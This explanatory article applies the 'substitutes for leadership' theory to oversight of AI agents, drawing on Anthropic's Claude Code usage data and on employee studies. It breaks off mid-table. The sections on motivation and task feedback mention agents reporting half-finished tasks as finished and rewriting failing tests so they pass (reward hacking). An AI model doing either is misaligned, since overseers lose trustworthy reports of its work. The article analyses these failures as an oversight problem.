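# What organisational features can substitute for direct human oversight of AI agents

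## What a supervisor does, and what the theory says can replace it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving each step. Direct human oversight means that a person instructs the agent, watches or checks its work, and can correct or stop it. This takes human attention, which becomes scarcer as agents work for longer and in larger numbers. Organisations therefore also rely on written procedures, automated tests, agents that review other agents, limits on what an agent can access, and rules of conduct that developers train into a model.

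Employers have long relied on similar arrangements for people. In 1978 two management researchers, Steven Kerr and John Jermier, published a theory, "substitutes for leadership", of when such arrangements do a supervisor's work. It lists thirteen features of workers, tasks and organisations that can make a supervisor's behaviour matter less, and researchers have since tied it to a statistical test. Its record in studies of employees is mixed, and nobody designed it for software. It is useful here mainly as a reminder to ask which part of a supervisor's work each feature replaces.

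Definitions of an agent vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The International AI Safety Report 2026 adds planning and reasoning, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. For oversight, the important feature is that an agent takes a series of steps without anyone approving each one.

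### Four functions of a supervisor

Supervision is a bundle of jobs, and it helps to pull four of them apart.

*Giving direction* means setting the goal, the standard and, where it matters, the method. A person directs an AI agent mostly in writing, before the work starts.

*Motivating effort* means getting the worker to try. Supervisors motivate people with pay, praise, encouragement and sometimes threats. Agents also sometimes do less than they can, for instance when they report a half-finished task as finished. They draw no salary, and it isn't obvious that they can be motivated as people are. Developers work on this gap mainly in training, well before the agent is used.

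*Checking work* means comparing it with the standard, either as it goes along or at the end.

*Stopping the work or answering for it* covers the power to halt or undo the work and the duty to explain it and bear the consequences. The two belong together because both depend on authority. A stranger with the right skills can check the work but can't call it off or take the blame for it.

In practice, oversight tends to mix these functions, as Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, illustrate. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off, and in data from late 2025 to early 2026, newer users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions behind them. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when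 the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. In terms of the four functions, these users give up much of the checking in advance but keep the power to stop the agent.

A count of interruptions is a poor measure of how often people catch a dangerous act, because people interrupt largely to give new instructions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which mostly means directing the agent. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The other listed reasons were that the user had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Preventing harm is not a listed category, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. The percentages are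 rough because Claude sorted the reasons.

Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before acting in 11%. The user still gives the direction, but the agent now decides when to involve them, and Anthropic concedes that the agent may not be choosing the right moments.

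Human involvement is less common on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Substitutes are therefore needed most on long, complicated tasks, where a supervisor's judgement might be most valuable.

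Before anyone can answer for an agent's work, someone has to establish whose agent did what. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on where AI safety researchers agree, finds the most progress on attribution, through identity credentials issued to individual agents. Compliance is uneven, and some popular agents ignore even "robots.txt", the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature and exist mostly within individual systems. A credential can identify the responsible party, but the duty to answer for the work has to come from a contract, a law or an employer.

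### Where the theory came from

For about twenty-five years from the early 1950s, American research on leadership focused on two kinds of behaviour. *Initiating structure* meant setting out who does what, by when and to what standard. *Consideration* meant warmth and concern for subordinates. Researchers measured both with questionnaires from Ohio State University and looked for correlations with satisfaction and performance. The results were inconsistent. Some studies found that structure helped, others found no relationship, and several found that subordinates whose bosses imposed more structure were less satisfied.

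Robert House faced an anomaly of this sort around 1970. Among white-collar professionals in the research and engineering departments of large manufacturers, more structure went with more satisfaction, contrary to the trend in earlier studies. Martin Evans then reported testing a related hypothesis in two organisations and finding support for it in only one. House's explanation was that the effect of structure depends on how much clarification people need. An engineer with a vague assignment welcomes a boss who clarifies it, while a worker with a dull job and perfectly clear instructions sees the same behaviour as nagging.

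This became path-goal theory, which House published in 1971. The theory holds that a leader's task is to supply what the work environment lacks, by clarifying which effort leads to which result and which result leads to which reward, and by removing obstacles. If the job already makes those links clear, the leader has little to add.

Kerr worked with House on this early research, and their 1971 paper with Alan Filley suggested that formal rules and occupational level might change how much a leader's behaviour matters. Kerr and Jermier later complained that researchers were resting their hypotheses on "trivially low correlations" and showing only that these had not arisen by chance (quoted in Garger, Jacques and Filippelli-DiManna, *Substitutes for Leadership in Learning Environments*). While most of the field responded to weak results by looking for a better measure of leadership, Kerr and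 Jermier suggested that the results might be correct, and that perhaps leaders often make little difference because something else already does what a leader would do.

That claim is more modest than the theory's name suggests. Kerr argued that a boss is one of several sources of control, and that managers create some of the others, such as a control system that executives installed years earlier. He did not predict the end of hierarchy. A recent reference entry, *Leadership substitutes theory* (2024), similarly describes the theory as still of interest because it helps examine whether people overestimate how much individual leaders matter to an organisation's performance.

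The theory took its picture of a supervisor from path-goal theory, which matters for AI agents because it shaped which supervisory functions the theory covers. Initiating structure roughly corresponds to giving direction, and consideration to motivation. Checking work enters only marginally, through setting standards and giving rewards. The theory has no real place for the power to halt the work or the duty to answer for it.

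### Thirteen characteristics and their counterparts in AI agents

Kerr and Jermier sorted their thirteen characteristics by whether they belong to the worker, the task or the organisation. Textbooks usually also label them as substitutes or neutralizers. A *substitute* improves the outcome directly and makes the supervisor's behaviour matter less, while a *neutralizer* blocks the supervisor's influence without replacing it. The table below takes these labels from eCampusOntario's *Substitutes for and Neutralizers of Leadership*, which covers eleven of the thirteen. The counterparts in AI agents are analogies, and the last column gives a judgement of how well each one holds.

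| Characteristic | Textbook label | Nearest counterpart in an AI agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker** | | | |
| Ability, experience, training and knowledge | Substitute | Skills from the model's training, plus documents the agent can consult | Close |
| Professional orientation | Substitute | Rules of conduct trained into the model | Partial |
| Need for independence | Not listed | A tendency to carry on without asking | Doubtful |
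| Indifference to organisational rewards | Neutralizer | No clear counterpart in an agent at work | None |
| **Task** | | | |
| Intrinsically satisfying task | Substitute | No established counterpart | None |
| Unambiguous, routine task with a fixed method | Substitute | A precisely specified task with one accepted procedure | Close |
| Task-provided feedback | Substitute | Passing and failing tests, error messages | Close |
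| **Organisation** | | | |
| Formalization | Substitute | Written goals, procedures and responsibilities in the agent's instructions | Close |
| Inflexibility | Neutralizer | Permission limits that software enforces | Partial |
| Close-knit, interdependent work groups | Substitute | Teams of agents that share and review work | Partial |
| Advisory and staff functions | Not listed | Specialist agents, search tools, security scanners | Partial |
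| Rewards outside the leader's control | Neutralizer | Training by a developer whom the user cannot direct | Doubtful |
| Spatial distance from the leader | Neutralizer | An agent that runs unattended, or faster than a person can read | Partial |

The close fits (ability, clear tasks, feedback and formalization) all work by providing information about how to do the job, what counts as done, and whether the last attempt succeeded. An agent can use this information without wanting anything. The same eCampusOntario table lists these features as substitutes for a leader's *instrumental* behaviour (guidance about the work), but not for *supportive* behaviour.

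The parts of the theory that fit AI agents poorly nearly all concern motives. Indifference to rewards is the clearest example. Garger and colleagues trace it to workers who see no link between effort and reward, or who want things that no job can give them. A manager can't motivate such people with a bonus. This indifference matters because it stops the supervisor from using rewards to influence the worker. The person deploying an AI agent never had that option, so the agent isn't an extreme case of a worker with no interest in pay. The word "reward" can also cause confusion because in reinforcement learning, a common way of training models, it means a numerical signal that developers use to adjust the model. Earlier rewards shaped how an agent behaves, but it doesn't collect them at work the way an employee collects wages.

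Intrinsic satisfaction has a similar problem. Whether a model can find a task satisfying is unsettled, and no established measure could show an employer that satisfaction was replacing supervision. Need for independence applies slightly better, since an agent can be more or less inclined to continue without consulting anyone. But that inclination may only reflect a product setting rather than a need of the kind people have.

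Professional orientation is harder to classify. Garger and colleagues describe it as a preference for horizontal over vertical relationships, meaning that the worker cares more about what fellow professionals think than about what the boss thinks. A doctor who refuses an improper order can point to medical ethics, and also has a licence and a reputation among colleagues to protect. Developers can train a model to follow a code of conduct, but this reproduces the content of professional standards without the community that watches over them, so the code would have to work without the fear of disgrace.

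Work groups can only partly replace a supervisor of AI agents, for a related reason. Human co-workers supply feedback, guidance and informal advice that would otherwise come from the boss, and agents can do the same for one another. But colleagues are useful as checkers partly because they differ in training, temperament and what they notice. Agents that run on the same model may all miss the same mistakes (usually called correlated errors), so their agreement adds little assurance.

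Garger and colleagues write that feedback from the task substitutes for leadership when results are immediately apparent, or when mistakes are easy to fix or hide. Visible results reduce the need for a supervisor, but mistakes that are easy to hide reduce the supervisor's influence without reducing that need. This distinction matters for AI agents. An agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes gets feedback from the task, but the feedback is worthless. This is reward hacking, which means meeting the measured goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

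The textbook labels are also less firm than a table makes them look. The standard example of a neutralizer is a computer-paced assembly line, because the supervisor can no longer speed the workers up or slow them down. But the line also replaces the supervisor in setting the pace. A union contract that ties pay to seniority neutralizes one means of motivation by stopping managers from rewarding merit, but eCampusOntario points out that the same contract also clarifies disciplinary procedures and the responsibilities of both sides.

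So whether a feature is a substitute or a neutralizer depends on which of the supervisor's functions is being considered. Suppose a company sets up an agent's software so that it cannot delete records from the customer database. This limit neutralizes direction, because the agent cannot carry out a manager's order to delete a record. It also substitutes for an attentive supervisor who would have stepped in to prevent a mistaken deletion.

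### Telling a substitute from a neutralizer

In 1986 Jon Howell, Peter Dorfman and Kerr proposed sorting the characteristics by what they do to the outcome instead of by where they are found. They kept substitutes and neutralizers and added the *enhancer*, a feature that strengthens the supervisor's effect, such as a group norm that favours cooperation with the boss. Researchers also use the term *supplement* for a feature that improves the outcome without changing the supervisor's effect.

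A single regression equation can separate the four:

Y = b0 + b1L + b2S + b3(L × S)

Y is the outcome, say a quality score. L is the amount of supervision and S is the amount of the feature, for instance how complete the written procedures are. The coefficient b1 is the effect of one more point of supervision when the feature is absent. The coefficient b2 is the effect of one more point of the feature when supervision is absent. The last coefficient, b3, captures how much each point of the feature changes the effect of supervision. Statisticians call this pattern *moderation*: the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Collecting the terms that contain L gives the quantity of interest:

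effect of one more point of supervision = b1 + b3S

As an invented example, let L and S both run from 0 to 5, with b1 = 0.5, b2 = 0.4 and b3 = −0.1. With no procedures (S = 0), each point of supervision raises quality by 0.5. With complete procedures (S = 5), the effect is 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 0. Complete procedures also add 0.4 × 5 = 2 points to the quality of unsupervised work. They are a substitute because they remove the supervisor's effect and raise quality themselves.

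If b2 is zero and the other values stay the same, supervision still has no effect at S = 5, but the feature now adds nothing of its own, which makes it a neutralizer. If b2 is 0.4 again and b3 is zero, the feature adds its 2 points and each point of supervision adds 0.5 whatever the level of S, which makes the feature a supplement. For an enhancer, b3 has to be positive. The next table shows the resulting scores, with b0 = 3 and, for the enhancer, b2 = 0 and b3 = 0.1.

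| Type of feature | Neither | Full supervision only | Full feature only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neutralizer | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Supplement | 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Enhancer | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 8 |

In the row for the substitute, full supervision without the feature gives 5.5, while the feature gives 5 with or without a supervisor. So the substitute makes the supervisor redundant but is not quite as good as full supervision. In this example, complete procedures give the same result as supervision at level 4. An organisation might happily give up half a point to free a skilled person for other work, but it should know that it is making that trade.

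The neutralizer's row shows why mistaking a neutralizer for a substitute is dangerous. Supervision has no effect in either case, so someone who checks only for that effect can't tell them apart, even though quality is 5 with a substitute and 3 with a neutralizer. When an agent works too fast for a person to follow, the overseer may make no difference simply because they have lost control.

The effect of supervision can also become negative. With b3 at −0.2, it would be zero at S = 2.5, and at S = 5 each further point of supervision would lower the outcome by half a point. Path-goal theory explains this in people by their resentment of instructions they don't need. An agent may not feel resentment, but a person who keeps overriding a sound procedure can still make the work worse.

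The coefficients are easy to misread, especially b2, which is the feature's effect when L is zero. Researchers often shift the scale so that zero stands for the average amount of supervision. If the average in the example is 4, the coefficient on S in the shifted equation becomes 0.4 − 0.1 × 4 = 0. The substitute now looks like a neutralizer to anyone who doesn't check where zero lies, even though the workplace and the data are the same. It is safer to work out the predicted outcomes for all four combinations, as in the table.

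If every well-documented job in a company is also lightly supervised, no regression can separate the effects of documentation and supervision. Researchers studying AI agents can avoid this problem by giving the same agent the same task many times under each of the four conditions, which few employers could do with their staff.

In a doctoral dissertation, Bowen surveyed 525 employees and 2,680 customers of retail eye-care departments to find out whether customers can substitute for leaders. Employees' job satisfaction and their views of service quality both correlated with the behaviour of customers and of leaders, so Bowen classed customers as supplements for those outcomes. When the outcome was management's ranking of the departments, Bowen concluded that customers did substitute for leaders. However, Bowen judged this by which of the two influences was a significant correlate, which is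 a looser test than the equation above. A leader's effect can fall short of significance at every level of customer involvement, and in that case customers have not replaced it.

A feature and a supervisor can also be connected by *mediation*, which Garger and colleagues contrast with moderation. In mediation, one variable carries the effect of another, as when a manager improves the work by writing a careful procedure. Jermier later explained that "substitutes" was meant as a generic term that could cover moderation, mediation or a direct effect. Much of what surrounds an AI agent looks like mediation, because whoever wrote the instructions and tests and chose the permissions gave direction in advance. That person no longer needs to be present, at least until the instructions go out of date or a case turns up that nobody foresaw.

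### Where the analogy stops

Researchers tested the theory on job satisfaction, commitment to the organisation, how clearly people understood their roles, and rated performance. Support was patchy even for these outcomes, which Podsakoff, Niehoff and colleagues, in *Do substitutes for leadership really substitute for leadership*, attribute partly to poor questionnaires. Satisfaction and commitment have no accepted equivalent in an AI agent, so much of the human evidence doesn't apply to agents, though the findings on rated performance carry over better.

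None of these outcomes measures whether a supervisor catches harmful acts, which is a large part of why people want oversight of AI agents. Even if harmful acts lowered the quality score, a rare disaster would barely change the average. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks. It scores 5 on 999 of them, but on the other it wipes a company's customer records and scores 0. The average is 4.995. A supervisor who prevented that act would have raised the average by only 0.005, so the estimated effect of supervision in a regression on quality scores would be close to zero. That estimate would be right about the average, but a company that dismissed the supervisor because of it would still lose its records.

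Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of 998,481 tool calls that is about 8,000 actions. Most were presumably harmless. To learn whether a procedure or an automated test can replace a person in checking irreversible actions, a study would have to count how many harmful ones each stops and how many each lets through.

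## Early field tests with police officers, hospital staff and factory teams

Kerr and Jermier published a questionnaire with their theory so that other researchers could test the theory. It has 55 statements in thirteen scales, one for each characteristic, and workers rate each statement from 1 (almost always untrue) to 5 (almost always true). For example, the scale for formalization (written goals, rules, procedures and responsibilities) includes the statement "My job responsibilities are clearly specified in writing."

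The statement includes the words "in writing" because a police officer may know exactly what the job requires only because a good sergeant explains it at the start of every shift. If the statement asked only whether responsibilities were clear, the sergeant's work would count as evidence that the officer doesn't need a sergeant. Bowen (1983) reviews the first tests of the theory in *Customers as Substitutes for Leadership in Service Organizations* and says that Kerr and Jermier tried to word the items to separate clarity that comes from the leader from clarity that comes from elsewhere.

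### Testing the theory on police officers

After trying nine of the scales in a laboratory, Kerr and Jermier surveyed police officers. They measured two outcomes, the officers' commitment to the organisation and their uncertainty about what the job required (role ambiguity). They also asked about the personal support superiors gave the officers and three ways superiors directed them, which were clarifying the role, assigning work and specifying procedures.

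Kerr and Jermier put all the leader behaviours and characteristics into one regression, then ran it again with only the predictors that seemed to matter. Intrinsically satisfying work was the most consistent substitute. Formalization was a substitute when the outcome was role ambiguity. The second regression included none of the officers' own characteristics that Kerr and Jermier had tested (ability and experience, professional orientation, and need for independence).

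The formalization result is weaker than it sounds. Officers who say their responsibilities are clearly written down will tend to say they know them, because the two questions are close in meaning. And a regression that includes leader behaviours and characteristics as separate predictors can show which of them are associated with the outcome, but not whether a sergeant matters less where the written rules are fuller, as the theory predicts.

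Police departments had long modelled themselves on the army, assuming that officers need a commander who gives orders and expects obedience. Jermier's second police study, *Leader Behavior in a Police Command Bureaucracy* (Jermier and Berkes, 1979), tested whether such commanders are good for morale. It surveyed 158 officers in a large Midwestern department with a short questionnaire and found little support for the military model. The best predictors of job satisfaction and commitment were variety in the work and a superior who let officers take part in decisions.

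Leaders did matter in this department, but on the second of its three watches the formal leader had minimal effect on morale. Jermier and Berkes attributed this to how the watch was organised, with officers patrolling in pairs and field training officers (experienced officers who teach newer ones on the job) working alongside them. A partner can offer advice and company all day, even though the sergeant may be in another part of the city.

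This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a weak comparison. If the 158 officers were split evenly, each watch would have only about 53, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. Watches also differ in more than their patrol arrangements, such as in the kinds of calls they receive and who commands them. These explanations are hard to separate with only three watches.

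Even if the explanation is right, the department still relied on supervision, because a field training officer also watches the work and corrects it. Guidance had moved from the formal leader to someone closer to the job, which may be sensible but saves less human attention than the word "substitute" suggests. The study also measured morale, which does not show whether a partner would report an officer for using excessive force. A loyal partner might be less likely to do so than a distant sergeant.

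### Written rules in hospitals

Jon Howell and Peter Dorfman thought that a regression including every variable was unsuitable for identifying which feature substitutes for which leader behaviour. In 1981 they published a stricter procedure and used it to study job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation among employees of a community hospital, including nurses.

As Bowen describes it, the procedure tests one feature against one leader behaviour at a time. The researcher first needs a believable account of how the feature could do that part of the leader's job. Next, the leader behaviour must be related to the outcome, at least among workers who have little of the feature, because otherwise there is no effect to replace. The feature must also be related to the outcome. Finally, the researcher enters the feature into a regression and then adds the leader behaviour. Howell and Dorfman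 call the feature a weak substitute if the leader behaviour still predicts the outcome, and a strong or very strong substitute if it no longer does.

Formalization was the only feature in the hospital that replaced the leader's effect. It was a very strong substitute for having a leader assign work, and in a second study from the same year, it was a strong substitute for having a leader specify procedures. Satisfying tasks and routine tasks were consistent but weak substitutes. "Supplements" is a better name for them, because weak substitutes don't remove the leader's effect. Close-knit work groups were also associated with higher satisfaction and commitment, but didn't replace the leader's effect.

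Two of the negative results are at least as interesting. One is that feedback from the task was associated with lower job satisfaction. People can dislike learning about their mistakes and still correct them, so this doesn't show that feedback fails to improve the work. A satisfaction score is weak evidence of whether a feature helps people do the job well.

In Howell and Dorfman's hospital study, professional orientation did not act as a substitute for leadership, even though the sample included nurses. Kerr had regarded professionals as one of the best examples of people who need little supervision, and Howell and Dorfman admitted they were surprised. They suggested that hospitals are often so bureaucratic that leaders remain important whatever their staff believe. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the police study had already found the same thing.

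There is also a problem with Howell and Dorfman's criterion for replacement. They reserve the label "very strong" for cases in which neither the leader behaviour nor its interaction with the feature has a significant effect. But a significant interaction is what would show that the leader matters less as the feature grows. Without one, the leader's effect disappears once the feature is in the equation, and ordinary correlation between the two can produce that result.

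Suppose that assigning work (L) has a correlation of 0.30 with job satisfaction (Y), that formalization (S) has a correlation of 0.50 with satisfaction, and that the two have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. These numbers are invented. When all three variables are on a standard scale, the leader's coefficient in the regression is:

(r_LY − r_SY × r_LS) / (1 − r_LS²) = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.36) = 0

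The leader appears to have no effect in the regression. One possible reason is that well-run wards happen to have both clear documents and clear leaders, but only the documents help. Another is mediation, in which the leader helps by writing the documents and keeping them up to date. The regression result would be the same in both cases, but the effect of dismissing the leader would be very different.

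### Colleagues, technology and customers

Sheridan, Vredenburgh and Abelson (1984) studied hospital nurses and, unlike most of the early tests, used job performance as an outcome. They concluded that the nurse's education, group cohesion and the technology of the work all substituted for the head nurse's leadership. The hospital's administrative climate appeared to neutralize it.

Their idea of a substitute also included a feature's effect on how often the leader acts, according to Bowen's description of a 1981 version of the research. A head nurse with well-educated staff may give fewer instructions because fewer are needed. To separate this from a feature's direct effect on the work, the researchers estimated each feature's effect twice, first without leadership in the equation and then with it. If a feature's coefficient fell from 0.30 to 0.22, for example, they would count 0.22 as its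 direct effect and the other 0.08 as working through the head nurse's behaviour.

This picture of supervision is realistic, since supervisors respond to the people they manage. But it broadens what counts as a "substitute". A head nurse may give fewer instructions, each of which still has a large effect. The feature has then reduced the demand for leadership without making it unimportant.

The 1981 results also suggest that attitudes are easier to predict than performance. The model accounted for about 33% of the variation in the nurses' job tension but only 13% of the variation in their performance. Administrative climate acted as a neutralizer for performance but not for tension. Professionalism acted as a substitute here, unlike in the police and community hospital studies, but the researchers used a similar name for a different measure, whether the nurse intended to stay in nursing. A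 nurse can plan to stay for the pay or the hours and care little about what other nurses think.

Bowen's study of an eye-care chain examined whether customers, who are outside the organisation, could substitute for leaders. Shop staff spend much of the day with customers, who tell staff what they want and react to what they get. But customers appeared to replace leaders for only one outcome, managers' ranking of the departments.

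Even that result is doubtful, because Bowen's test did not distinguish positive from negative correlations, so a customer who hinders employees could qualify as a substitute as easily as one who helps them. Bowen separated supportive customers, who for example made the job more pleasant, from customers who told employees what to do and how to do it. Supportive customers were associated with better results on all four outcomes (employees' satisfaction, their opinion of the service, customers' opinion of the service, and the ranking), while customers who gave instructions were associated with worse results on all four.

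Causation may also run the other way. People rarely tell an optician how to fit glasses unless the fitting is going badly, so poor service may produce the instructions. A survey at a single point in time can't show which causes which. The response rates add some uncertainty too. 54% of employees returned the questionnaire, but only 15% of the 17,866 customers who received one did, and those who replied may have been unusually pleased or annoyed.

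Formalization was the most successful feature in the hospital, but in the eye-care shops it acted mainly as a supplement, with written policies and the boss both helping. This may be because a rulebook can cover the assignment of hospital duties more completely than individual customers' requests.

Bowen had also planned to test professional orientation but dropped it because answers to the three questions meant to measure it were too inconsistent with one another. Their reliability was 0.38, where 1 means perfect consistency. Two of the three questions came word for word from Kerr and Jermier's questionnaire, and Podsakoff and colleagues later found that revised versions of the scales were substantially more reliable. Bad questions may therefore explain some of the early failures of professional orientation.

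### Removing supervisors from a factory

All of these studies looked for correlations in workplaces as they were. Toby Wall and colleagues (1986) did a more informative study of a confectionery plant where shop-floor employees worked in autonomous groups of eight to twelve and some supervisory posts disappeared. They compared these groups with conventionally managed ones.

Parker (1994), in *Towards a new approach to job design research within modern manufacturing*, explains how such groups are supposed to work. A group takes on a set of tasks that make up a whole product or stage of production. Its members decide who does what and how, and may also help set production goals and choose new members. When something goes wrong, the people nearest to it can deal with it before it disrupts other parts of the factory. If the group still has a supervisor, they mostly manage its dealings with people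 outside it.

A group that works without a supervisor has many duties to take over. The Healthy Work Campaign (2019) lists what supervisors did in a 35-person sweets-making department before a similar redesign. They assigned tasks, set machine speeds, arranged breaks, monitored hygiene, safety and quality, recorded data for management, and maintained discipline. A group can easily share out tasks and breaks. Discipline is harder, because members have to confront someone they will work beside the next day and usually have no authority to impose a penalty.

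Workers in the autonomous groups at the confectionery plant were more satisfied with their jobs. *Semi-Autonomous Work Teams* (Charles, 2000) reports that Wall and colleagues found no difference in commitment, motivation or mental health, and that staff turnover was higher. Parker, whose thesis Wall supervised, adds that the groups did not seem to improve work performance, and quotes the researchers' own conclusion that there were "specific rather than wide-ranging effects".

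Productivity did rise, but Charles notes that Wall and colleagues themselves warned this may have come from employing fewer people. For example, a plant with 100 workers and 10 supervisors might produce 11,000 boxes of sweets a day, or 100 per employee. If it removes six supervisors and still produces 11,000 boxes, output per employee rises to about 106 and the company saves six salaries, although nobody is working faster or better.

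This result is fairly encouraging for the theory of substitutes, though disappointing for anyone who hoped that autonomy would make people work harder. A substitute only has to keep the work at the same standard when the supervisor leaves, and the groups may have done that if performance held steady with fewer supervisors.

However, the experiment can't quite establish that the autonomous groups replaced supervision. It compared supervised workers without autonomy to autonomous workers with less supervision. A full test would also need workers with neither, to find out whether their output would fall. Perhaps the supervisors had contributed little to output, in which case the groups had little to replace. Nobody assigned workers to the conditions at random, so the two sets may also have differed from the start.

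Satisfaction and productivity did not cover everything that supervisors had done. Neither Charles nor Parker lists discipline among the experiment's outcomes. The closest measure is turnover, which could have risen because more people resigned or because managers dismissed more people for misconduct. Only dismissals for misconduct would suggest that the groups had trouble keeping order. In either case, the cost of recruiting and training new staff would reduce the savings on supervisors.

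Later research on autonomous teams followed a similar pattern. Charles describes a 1991 study by Cordery, Mueller and Smith of a new mineral processing plant, where autonomous groups were more satisfied and committed than workers at conventionally managed sites. The advantage faded with time, and both turnover and absence were higher in the autonomous groups. Charles also surveyed a manufacturer three times over nineteen months as it introduced nine semi-autonomous teams. The teams brought some benefits, which again seemed to decline. Even with semi-autonomous teams, the supervisor still played a key part in whether team members worked well together.

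### Which features replaced a leader

| Workers | Outcome | Apparent replacement for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Police officers | Role ambiguity and commitment | Satisfying work; formalization, for role ambiguity |
| 158 officers in one police department | Satisfaction and commitment | Patrol partners and field training officers, on one watch of three |
| Staff of a community hospital | Satisfaction and commitment | Formalization |
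| Hospital nurses | Job performance | Education, group cohesion and technology |
| 525 employees of one eye-care chain | Managers' ranking of departments | Customers, on a loose test |
| Groups of eight to twelve in one confectionery plant | Work performance | Possibly the group itself |

Formalization has the best record as a substitute, and it replaced direction about who does which task and how. This is encouraging for AI agents, which also take most of their direction in writing. But the evidence concerns how people felt about their jobs, not how well they did them, and in the eye-care chain formalization only supplemented the boss.

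Much of the evidence comes from single employers, so a result may reflect one department's shift system or one factory's managers. The studies also used different tests, which makes their results harder to compare. For instance, some of the features that substituted for a head nurse might count only as supplements by the standard Howell and Dorfman applied in their hospital study.

The police and hospital surveys measured attitudes or general performance, not serious mistakes such as an unlawful arrest or a wrong dose.

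## Large employee surveys and the dispute over common-source bias

Most early tests used a questionnaire with some poor scales and surveyed the staff of a single employer. From the late 1980s Philip Podsakoff, an American management researcher, and a changing group of co-authors tried to fix both problems with better questions and much larger samples. They repeatedly found that the thirteen characteristics predicted how employees felt and performed, but they rarely found that a characteristic changed the leader's effect, which is what the theory says a substitute does. In 2002 a different team suggested that even the positive findings in this literature might result from getting every measure from the same people.

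### What the large surveys found

Farh, Podsakoff and Cheng (1987) reported one of the first of these surveys, conducted in Taiwan, in *Culture-Free Leadership Effectiveness Versus Moderators of Leadership Behavior*. They examined bosses' use of contingent reward, meaning praise or other rewards that depend on how well someone works, and noncontingent punishment, meaning reprimands given regardless of what the person has done. Contingent reward was associated with better performance and satisfaction, and noncontingent punishment was generally associated with worse. None of the situational variables reversed either relationship, which Farh and colleagues counted as evidence against the theory.

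Reversal is a stricter standard than the regression test described earlier, though, which only requires a substitute to reduce the leader's effect to zero. A feature that cut the effect of praise from 0.4 to 0.1 would make praise much less important without reversing its effect. It also isn't clear that the praise caused the performance. If bosses reward good work, good workers will report more rewards even if the rewards don't improve their performance.

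By 1993 Podsakoff and colleagues had rewritten the questionnaire. They tested the new version, which had 74 statements, on 372 MBA students who also had jobs. They wanted to know whether statements about one characteristic, such as formalization, produced consistent answers, and whether those answers differed from the answers about other characteristics. The new scales did much better than the old ones on both counts. The researchers then surveyed 612 employees of three organisations.

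Many of the thirteen characteristics helped predict the employees' performance, attitudes and understanding of their roles. But few changed the effect of the leader's behaviour in the way Howell, Dorfman and Kerr had specified. This was a bad result for the theory because the earlier failures could reasonably be blamed on poor questions, and better questions hadn't helped much.

Podsakoff and MacKenzie (1994), in *An Examination of the Psychometric Properties and Nomological Validity*, tested the long questionnaire and a shorter one of 41 statements on samples of 411 and 1,235 people. In 1995 they published an analysis of 1,235 employees in 265 work groups, an average of just under five people each. Grouping employees helps establish what a rating describes. If all five people under one boss agree that she gives clear instructions, she probably does. If two agree and three don't, either she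 treats them differently or the ratings mostly reflect the raters.

The largest single survey, reported in *Transformational Leader Behaviors and Substitutes for Leadership as Determinants of Employee Satisfaction* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and Bommer, 1996), covered 1,539 employees in many industries and at many job levels. It used a newer idea of what leaders do, transformational leadership, in which leaders set out a vision, act as role models and encourage people to rethink how they work. Again, few characteristics changed the leader's effect. Leader behaviours and characteristics each predicted outcomes independently, and together they explained substantially more of the variation than earlier leadership research had. Several leader behaviours also correlated with several characteristics. Perhaps good leaders create clear tasks and close-knit groups, but employees who like their boss may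 also describe everything else at work more favourably.

The same three researchers published a meta-analysis in 1996 that pooled 435 relationships from 22 studies. On average, the characteristics accounted for more of the variation in attitudes, role perceptions and performance than leader behaviours did, after allowing for the overlap between the two. This is good evidence that researchers who study only leaders miss much of what is associated with satisfaction and performance at work.

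The meta-analysis is much weaker evidence of substitution because it combined correlations between pairs of variables, such as formalization and satisfaction. Those correlations cannot show whether the leader matters less where formalization is high. "Supplement" describes most of what these surveys found better than "substitute".

### The charge of 2002

Dionne, Yammarino and colleagues (2002), in *Neutralizing substitutes for leadership theory*, collected data from 49 organisations, where 940 subordinates rated 156 leaders. They tested for moderation and for mediation, in which the leader works through the characteristic. The data generally supported neither, leaving only the conclusion that "leadership matters". They suggested that the significant effects in earlier studies might be a statistical artefact of common-source bias.

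The failure of mediation deserves as much attention as the failure of moderation, because people direct AI agents largely through documents. However, the study measured leaders by how their subordinates described them, and a procedure that a manager wrote three years ago might have little connection with how that manager behaves today.

Common-source bias is the inflated correlation that can arise when the same people report both the cause and the outcome. For example, eight employees might each rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly their boss gives instructions and how good their team's work is. In a neutral mood, their two ratings would be uncorrelated. But if four are in a good mood, which adds a point to every answer, and four are in a bad mood, which subtracts one, the two ratings will be correlated.

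| Employee | Boss, neutral mood | Work, neutral mood | Effect of mood | Boss, as recorded | Work, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | +1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
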